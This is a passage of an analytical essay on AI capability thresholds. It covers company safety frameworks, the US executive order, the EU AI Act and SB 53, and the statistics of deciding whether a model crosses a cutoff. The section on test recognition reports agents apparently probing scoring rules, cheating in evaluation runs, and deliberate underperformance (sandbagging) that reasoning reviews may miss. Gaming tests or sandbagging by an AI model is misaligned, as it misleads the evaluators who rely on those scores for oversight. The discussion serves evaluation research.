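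Measuring the speedup requires a definition of a model generation. If four weeks is a fifth of the normal time, a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a little under 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If that step counts as a generation, OpenAI was working almost twice as fast as in 2024. Otherwise, the two dates can't be used to estimate the speedup. Release dates are a poor guide to development time anyway, and a company can choose when to release a model and what to call it.

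OpenAI's own policy makes this problem more serious. One of its five criteria for tracking a category is that the capabilities are measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. The Critical definition of self-improvement barely seems to meet that criterion.

Still, lowering the threshold to a twofold speedup would address the complaint about lateness but worsen the one about measurability, because a twofold speedup is much harder to distinguish from normal progress than a fivefold one. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was about 2, with 1.3 and 3 both plausible. An estimate of 5 with the same relative uncertainty would range from roughly 3 to 7.5, and even the low end would be clearly unusual.

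The essay proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, as determined by an independent body. This would replace a vague definition with a number that an outside group already measures. But somebody would have to build enough test tasks that take a skilled person weeks or months, and a model might speed up research considerably before it could complete such tasks alone. The time horizon seems better as one of several triggers than as the only one.

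Independent evaluation would be useful whichever measure OpenAI chose. In the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator.

### Google DeepMind's early alerts

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The framework also sets similar levels for biological and other weapons and for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations.

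Google also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the first if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Google gives no number for "substantially", while Anthropic requires a doubling and OpenAI a fivefold speedup. The same acceleration could therefore cross one company's threshold and be far below another's.

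Google adds an earlier alert threshold to each set of tests as a safety margin. A model should set off the alert when a later version might reach the critical level before the next tests. In the first version of the policy, from 2024, Google aimed to test whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview set off the cyber alert in 2025, Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a revision might within a few months. It sped up its work on safeguards in response. Such an alert gives a company time to prepare without forcing it to treat an uncertain result as a crossed threshold.

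In its alert, Google called for action before anyone had confirmed that a model had crossed a threshold, because it was worried about what a future version might do. OpenAI did the same in its August announcement because it was unsure what its current model could already do. A company needs to allow for both kinds of uncertainty, since a model can be close to a threshold and also more capable than tests show.

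### xAI's limits on behavior

xAI sets two numerical limits in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things such as biological or chemical weapons. The model must also give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally.

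These cutoffs measure behavior rather than capability. A weak model that answers every dangerous question could fail the limit on restricted queries even if all its answers are wrong, while a very dangerous model that refuses 96% of those queries would pass. A capability test would probably rank the second model as more dangerous.

An answer rate also depends heavily on the set of queries, so it means little unless that set is specified. In tests by OpenAI, not xAI, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests, well under xAI's limit of 5%. But the same model refused only 59% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Up to 41% of those attempts may have succeeded, more than eight times xAI's limit.

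The limit on dishonesty is so permissive that a model could give dishonest answers 49% of the time and still meet it. If xAI publishes its queries and results, the limit is precise enough for outsiders to check. A behavioral limit can be a useful condition for releasing a model, but it can't replace a capability threshold, because it doesn't show what would happen if somebody removed or bypassed the safeguards.

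### How the policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares twelve company policies with risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Its 65 criteria cover how companies identify, assess and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%.

Companies could improve a lot by copying one another, but one that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%. Almost no companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

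These scores measure what companies had written by December 2025, not what they do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's response to Astra included delays and security measures that a reader could not have predicted from its policy. However, vague written commitments make it hard to judge whether a response was adequate, since there is little to compare it with.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government has an advantage over the companies in setting a cyber threshold, because it knows more about attackers and about the systems they might target. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

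1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the development of a classified benchmark for advanced cyber ability.
2. The director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
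4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer select those partners together.

The government's 30 days of access come before the model's release to the partners, not to the public. If only the partners then have the model for another month, the public gets it about two months after the government does. An earlier draft of the order allowed the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

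Designation is also meant to help defenders. The order directs agencies to make covered models available, where appropriate, to operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is useful to the hospital too, if the hospital gets access before attackers do and has people who can fix the flaws.

The threshold covers only cyber ability. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order also explicitly creates no licensing or approval requirement for new models.

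The order gave officials 60 days to set all this up. In July, as the deadline approached, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted that the government had released no procedures, standards or definitions. A White House official then announced that the framework had met its deadline and that talks on next steps were underway (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

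The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) examined it in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether participating developers could still share their models with other governments. The last question matters because a second government's tests could reveal errors in the American ones.

### The European Union and California

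Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, like the one in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but without a fixed delay such as one year. The Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability, and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

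A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute criterion or of learning that a model will meet it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

For that decision, the Commission considers criteria in an annex to the Act. They include:

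- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model can handle
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use
- the number of users, with a presumption of high market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU

The Act names no benchmark and sets no score. The Commission can therefore replace saturated tests easily, but a developer below the compute threshold cannot reliably predict whether the Commission will designate its model. The Commission can also change the compute threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are faster than amending the law.

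California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most extensive duties, including publishing a policy that explains how they set thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe and how they assess whether a model has crossed them. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft proposal for when the government could block a model uses the same numbers.

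The state doesn't choose the capability thresholds, but it can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own policy. The fines make voluntary commitments enforceable, though they could also encourage companies to write vaguer ones. A company can more easily dispute a violation if it promised extra review for "significant" capabilities rather than at an ECI of 170. Companies may change their policies, as long as they publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

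To help keep its compute threshold from becoming outdated, the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers.

| Rule | Trigger | Who chooses the capability threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Result of a classified cyber test | The director of the NSA | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
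| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation by the Commission | The law sets a general standard, which the Commission applies | Duties to test the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer | Published safety policies and reports, with fines for breaking them |

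A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fall under the EU's presumption but not under SB 53. If it were also very good at hacking, it could be a covered frontier model in the United States. Meeting the threshold in one of these three rules does not by itself trigger either of the others.

### Who decides, and who can check

Several critics say the American system is less voluntary than the order suggests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that the administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears in June, before the framework existed. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the administration then pressured OpenAI into limiting GPT-5.6 to companies vetted by the government, and OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

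The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Just Security, a law and policy forum, points out that mandatory licensing would need a basis in law, which the order does not invoke, and that courts would stop it without one. But courts offer little protection to a company that complies because it fears what the government might do next. If the company formally agrees to a delay, it may have no government order to challenge.

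The government's best argument for keeping the test secret is that models may learn the answers to public tests in training, as OpenAI feared with Astra and ExploitBench. A developer that knew the questions could also train a model to fail them and avoid designation. Publishing tests based on unknown flaws in real systems would give attackers a list of targets.

These reasons justify hiding the test questions, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding a threshold that is stated in words. OpenAI publishes its definition of Critical but keeps some of its tests private, and knowing the definition doesn't help a model pass as harmless. Publishing an exact numerical cutoff is harder to justify, since a developer might aim just below it. Even then, the government could publish what kind of ability the cutoff represents, what margin of error it allows and how often it revises the number.

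Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. A benchmark can have broken tasks, or a cutoff so low that nearly every new model crosses it. Researchers often find such errors in public benchmarks by examining the questions. Only the few people with access can check a classified benchmark this way, and most of them may work for the agencies that built it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside validation. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it may have its own reasons for wanting early access to a model that finds unknown software flaws. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but the public doesn't know what limits the framework contains.

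Companies also have a conflict of interest. A company loses money when it delays a model, so it may be too slow to declare that the model has crossed a threshold, while an agency that gains access to a model by designating it may be too quick to do so. The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest, but notes that Critical is still "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI".

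Supporters of the order can reply that somebody has to begin, and that a government test is better than none. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a firmer basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order. The article also argues that the new order should have made review mandatory. If Congress ever made it mandatory, it could build on a working test, although a secret cutoff would be much harder to defend once companies had to obey it.

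The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that would leave the benchmark classified. Federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would act as outside assessors, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would also publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A company that doesn't get early access now can't tell whether it failed to qualify or the government preferred a competitor.

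The research centers already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they work under contract for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be only partly independent of the agency whose work they were checking. They would probably catch technical errors, such as broken tasks or unstable scores, but they might be less willing to tell the NSA that its threshold was in the wrong place.

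The Michael Dukakis Institute instead proposes a public registry of models that have crossed significant thresholds, with the supporting evaluations and the safeguards each model requires. This would make it easier to compare a Critical rating from OpenAI with an alert from Google, for example. The registry could include a government designation and its date without revealing any test questions. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues would probably approve, since they strongly favored outside verification.

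Publishing more would also restrain the government. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. If the definition were published, a company could object when officials held back a model that did not meet it, and the public could question a decision to let through a model that did.

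## Errors in the score near the cutoff

A score can rank models reliably and still leave it unclear which side of a cutoff a model is on. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, an AI agent passes a task if its work scores at least 85% overall and no part falls below a minimum grade. Across 1,463 runs with 19 combinations of model and agent software, the agents passed 32% of the time. They would have passed 54% of the time with a cutoff of 75%, and 7% of the time with a cutoff of 95%. The ranking of the 19 combinations hardly changed for cutoffs between 75% and 90%, where its rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.94.

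A buyer who only wants the best agent can therefore mostly ignore the choice of cutoff, but it matters to anyone who needs to know whether a particular piece of work passes. About 22% of all runs scored between 75% and 85%, where a modest scoring error could have changed the result.

### Chance error

Suppose a model scores 168 on a scale like the ECI, the cutoff is 170 and the score has a standard error of 3. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, meaning the average the model would get over many comparable tests. The cutoff is two-thirds of a standard error above the measured score. If errors follow a normal distribution and the testers know nothing else about the model, there is about a 25% chance that its true score is above 170. (Epoch AI's published range for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of about 2, so 3 is a little pessimistic.)

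If review starts only at a measured score of 170, a model whose true score is exactly 170 goes unreviewed half the time. To reduce that chance to 5% when the standard error is 3, the developer has to start reviews 1.645 standard errors lower, at 170 − 1.645 × 3, or about 165. The table shows how often models would get a review under each rule.

| True score | Reviewed if the trigger is 170 | Reviewed if the trigger is 165 |
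|---|---|---|
| 160 | less than 0.1% | 5% |
| 163 | 1% | 25% |
| 165 | 5% | 50% |
| 168 | 25% | 84% |
| 170 | 50% | 95% |
| 172 | 75% | 99% |

Lowering the trigger by 5 points causes more false alarms. If models were spread evenly along the scale, it would cause about four times as many, but it would also prevent about 95% of the misses. If scores rise 14 points a year, reviews would start about four months earlier. The 5 points are in addition to any safety margin for progress between tests.

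A more precise test needs a smaller allowance, but greater precision can require many more questions. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark for comparing human and AI reasoning, has 37 questions. Repeated runs of the same model varied by a standard deviation of 0.08 on its scale, while the limited number of questions contributed a standard error of 0.15. The combined error is 0.17, and even unlimited reruns would reduce it only to 0.15. Halving the error from the questions would take four times as many questions. Only five people took the test, which added about as much uncertainty to a model's rank among humans as the choice of questions did. A cutoff based on human performance is also uncertain if it relies on only a few people's scores.

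*AusClinBench* (2026) tests models against Australian clinical policy. Models fail if the whole 95% interval around the leading model's score is below the threshold, and pass if the whole interval is above it. GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The threshold is 95%, which falls inside that interval, so the result is undecided. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, the test would need about 350 questions to put the whole interval below the threshold.

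An earlier version of the answer key had one wrong answer, which left the leading model with 126 correct answers. A second such error would have led to the verdict that models fail. The leading model's score is also the highest of 28 uncertain estimates, so it is more likely than the others to be inflated by luck.

The benchmark's developers set no maximum number of questions. If testers keep adding questions and checking the verdict, they are more likely to reach a decision by chance. The developers also raised the threshold from 90% to 95% after seeing results, which made it easier for models to fail. The interval still includes both thresholds, so the change doesn't affect the current verdict. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is similarly inconclusive about a threshold of 2, since anything from 1.3 to 3 is plausible.

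### Weak elicitation

Adding questions to the test reduces chance error, but not errors that push the score in one direction. One of the most common of these is weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, through tools, prompts, training and computing time. If they do it badly, the score is too low.

A test that counts refusals as failures can greatly underestimate a model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High for hacking ability, would have scored near zero on such a test because it refused advanced cybersecurity requests.

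Testers can find these problems by reading test transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) analyzed 6,390 transcripts of its own automated tests and found refusals and faults in tool use. METR tries to catch such faults before the main test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff choose the agent software and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, which is kept separate so that the staff can't tune the setup to the test itself.

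METR's template for developers sets a stricter standard for dangerous abilities. To conclude that a model can't do a task, testers must make the kind of effort a malicious actor with full access to the model might make. This may include training the model to attempt harmful tasks, which should remove many refusals.

### Computing time per task

A limit on computing time also makes the score too low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models with different budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It estimated an 80% time horizon on hacking tasks, meaning the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The same model would be below an 8-hour cutoff on the small budget and well above it on the large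 one.

A fixed token budget affects the hardest tasks most, and these are often the tasks that a threshold for dangerous ability concerns. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that a person could do in a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

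Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The budget could therefore change a slope ratio like the one Anthropic uses to measure acceleration.

Extra computing time improves scores only up to a point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports diminishing returns and a plateau for models from every release period in its data. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing time helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit.

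Testers can raise the budget until the score stops rising, and treat any earlier result as a minimum. This gets expensive, because in AISI's hacking tests each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

Comparisons between agents and people also depend on the budget. In a note from July, METR (2026) treats ability as a function of spending and expects agents' scores to level off at lower spending than people's on most current tasks. An agent might therefore beat an expert when both have $100 to spend and lose when both have $10,000.

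### Tools and teams of agents

A single agent with basic tools may score well below what a team of agents with better tools could achieve. METR's data on GPT-5 suggest how much repeated attempts alone can add. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, for an overall success rate of roughly half. An attacker who ran many copies and could recognize a success, such as a working exploit, might solve about two-thirds. More attempts wouldn't help with the remaining third, though better tools or agents with different roles might.

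Published reference scores can already include gains from sampling a model many times. For example, METR's template lists a score of 73.1% for o1-preview on ProtocolQA, which came from taking the most common of 32 answers. A developer who compared that score with a new model's single answers would underestimate the new model. The tested version of o1-preview also had safeguards in place, so refusals may have lowered its score.

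The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends using consistent prompts to compare models and checking whether a model failed because it refused or because it lacked the ability. But a setup that suits an old model may keep a new one from showing its full ability. For a threshold decision, it seems better to use the best setup found for each model and report results from the standard setup as well. METR's template requires testers to try whatever tools and multi-agent setups would make success most likely.

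### Questions seen in training

If a model's training data included the test questions or their answers, its score is usually too high. Such contamination can be hard to tell apart from real ability. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that were public, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. For most other models, the estimate changed by only 5 to 10%.

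Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine learning tasks that involve optimization, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks of that kind. METR therefore suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. That explanation is plausible, but whether the model crossed a 10-hour cutoff would still depend on which tasks the evaluator included.

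The usual remedy for contamination is to keep tasks private or write new ones, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8. But new tests tend to be small. With 20 independent tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. A tester who removes the contamination may therefore end up with a score too imprecise to compare with the cutoff.

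### Test recognition and deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a test may act differently than it would in ordinary use. Its score is too high if it satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task, and too low if it cautiously avoids steps it would otherwise take. In August 2026, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in a July evaluation had apparently tried to find out how the scoring worked.

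METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating in its own tests. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. Excess caution is harder to spot, because it can look just like a lack of ability. One check would be to compare results on the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, makes the score too low. It is probably the hardest of these errors to rule out, because a model that can do a task may give the same wrong answer as one that can't. In its assessment of GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped staff conclude that GPT-5 was probably not deliberately holding back. It also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR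 more confidence that the results weren't misleading.

The checklist depends on the developer's word, and the review works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. A review that finds nothing wrong would be less reassuring for a model like Astra, which has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor. Training the model on the tasks may reveal an ability it was hiding, but a failure after this training doesn't prove the ability is absent.

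### Time horizons beyond a working day

Measurement is also becoming harder because people are running out of tasks hard enough to test the models. In March 2025, the longest time horizon in METR's tests was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

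They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people who did the same coding and optimization tasks. When this happens, the comparison gives only a minimum for the model's ability, as a perfect score on a benchmark does. Finding better people is expensive, and each of them would need more than three working days to do a 27-hour task.

The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimated in March that 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If nobody completed a task, researchers estimated its length, and 80% of their estimates were within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are probably overestimates, because an unusually high estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. This would make the best models' horizons look too long.

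A model's score is less certain when it is near the top of the range that the tasks can measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a best estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. METR warned that its older tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

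The choice of tasks and the method of calculation also affect the score. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A model can get a lower score for doing better because of the curve METR fits to the results. In one analysis, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length.

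The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of progress. An error that affects all models equally cancels out when measuring the speed of progress, but not when comparing one model with a fixed cutoff.

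METR has started to test abilities that are harder to score, such as judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such results depend on who grades them, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

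Another option is to measure how much a model helps people with real research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This method doesn't require an estimate of how long the task would take without AI. But the study was a pilot on a single task, and comparing two models doesn't show how close either is to a danger level.

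### What a test report should state

Most of the systematic errors make a model look less capable than it is. A score just below the cutoff is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the chance error alone suggests. A score above it is harder to explain away, unless the model cheated or had seen the questions. To let others judge a threshold decision, a test report should state:

- the cutoff, the rule for deciding and the maximum number of questions, all fixed before the results were known
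- the score with its margin of error, and whether the verdict is above, below or undecided
- the computing budget per task, and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped
- the tools, agent software, number of attempts and any extra training, as well as how the testers counted refusals
- the results with and without public questions
- how many runs involved cheating, and how the score changes if they count as failures
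- the evidence on deliberate underperformance, including which parts rely on the developer's word

Reporting a test in more detail doesn't help if the test is too weak to support the decision. If the result is undecided, a different kind of test may be more useful than more runs of the same one. The Frontier Model Forum describes two alternatives. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether the model has a particular skill that experts think an attacker would need to cause severe harm, such as the ability to guide a novice through laboratory work. In a threat simulation, they recreate a large part of an attack under safe conditions and measure how far people get with the model's help.

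METR's template puts the burden on the developer when these tests leave doubt. The developer must give an internal committee and an outside organization a report on what the model can't do. Those two bodies decide together which abilities the evidence rules out. For any dangerous ability that it doesn't rule out, the developer must add the required safeguards or stop development and deployment until they are in place.

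## Whether a general score tracks danger

Even if testers could measure a model's general score without any of these errors, they would still have to ask how closely it tracks the abilities that worry people, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon.

### How far abilities rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

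Another way to measure this is to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If one sum captures nearly all of it, a single number loses little information. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found that one sum captured 79% of the variation among 96 model configurations with results on all 12 benchmarks studied. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half, but its benchmarks are more varied, including video and computer-use tests, and Epoch AI had to estimate the missing scores.

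Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 model on almost any test. A reviewer comparing this month's models needs to know whether abilities also go together among models of the same age. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the main factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the true drop could be zero or twice as large.

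The general factor may also have weakened when reasoning models arrived. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, and the factor was still dominant in Zhu's data from July 2026.

Zhu also tested how well a general score predicts a particular ability. He hid each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its results from the other eleven. Their plain average accounted for 77% of the variation, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If a dangerous ability followed the general score equally closely, with normally distributed errors, a model predicted to be half a standard deviation below the danger level would have about a one-in-seven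 chance of being above it.

### What a general score can flag

The best reason to use a general score is that nobody can write a test for a danger they haven't thought of. Whether the score would flag such a danger depends on why abilities rise together, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them together because customers want them all.

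In the deep world, a jump in the general score is a warning about every ability, including untested ones, but in the contingent world it is a warning only about abilities developers have worked on. Even then, hacking ability would probably rise with the general score, because it overlaps with software engineering, which all the leading companies work on, but the ability to help with biological weapons might not.

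Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent view. After removing the general factor, it found that the next-largest pattern separates Claude models from the rest. Claude models do better on agentic tasks than their general ability suggests, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently didn't spread to everything else. The evidence is weak because the pattern is barely stronger than one would expect from random data.

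Claude Mythos Preview is a better example for people who favor a general score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) estimates that the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. By the slopes Anthropic published, it was also about six months ahead of the company's earlier trend in general ability. Someone who had seen only the general jump would have had good reason to test for hacking. (Anthropic's index may include hacking tests, so the two results aren't fully independent.)

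A broad score is also hard to inflate by training for one test. If a composite averages 20 benchmarks equally, a gain of 20 percentage points on one raises the average by one point. A developer can still inflate the score by training for many of the tests, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges about the ECI.

### Equal scores, opposite profiles

Two invented models illustrate the case against a general score. Each model's general score is the plain average of its scores in four fields, on a scale like the ECI. The danger threshold is 175 in each of two fields, biology and cyber offense.

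| Model | Mathematics | Software | Biology | Cyber offense | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 170 | 170 | 180 | 160 | 170 |
| B | 170 | 170 | 160 | 180 | 170 |

A composite cutoff of 172 lets both models through, although each is 5 points above the danger level in one field. A cutoff of 168 sends both to review, but the reviewers can't tell from the score which field to check. If they brought in only hacking experts, they would clear A despite catching the problem in B.

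On a real index, a dangerous field may count for even less than a quarter. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate cyber index. A model trained mainly for hacking could therefore get much better at it without much change in its general score. Cisco has already released a family of specialized models, called Antares, that looks for vulnerabilities in code, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Cisco built Antares for defense, but attackers also need to find vulnerabilities.

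Even hacking takes more than one ability. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and Epoch AI's cyber index mostly measures exploitation. Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance in exploiting flaws, but less clearly one in finding them, because earlier models were already good at that. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

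In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in chemistry and biology. They measured how much hazardous knowledge 12 commercial models had, how well the models resisted manipulation, and how usable their harmful answers were. The correlations between these measures ranged from only 0.33 to 0.56. However, resistance to manipulation reflects a model's safeguards rather than its abilities, so these figures don't show that dangerous abilities are unrelated to one another.

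How easily ability leads to harm also differs between fields. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that a cyberattack can take place entirely online, while making a pathogen requires biological materials and physical experiments. Hacking could therefore become dangerous at a much lower general score than help with biology does, and a single cutoff can't be right for both.

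### Cheap models and repeated attempts

A general score normally leaves out the price of using the model. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports on tests by XBOW, a cybersecurity company. By August, mid-tier models could complete many of the moderately complex hacking tasks they had struggled with six months earlier, and they were cheap enough to run repeatedly.

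Suppose a leading model succeeds at an attack 60% of the time and costs $100 per attempt, while a cheap one succeeds 20% of the time and costs $10. For $100, an attacker can run the cheap model ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%.

Real attempts are less independent than that, and XBOW has a commercial interest in the subject. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a similar result from a controlled test by Epoch AI. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

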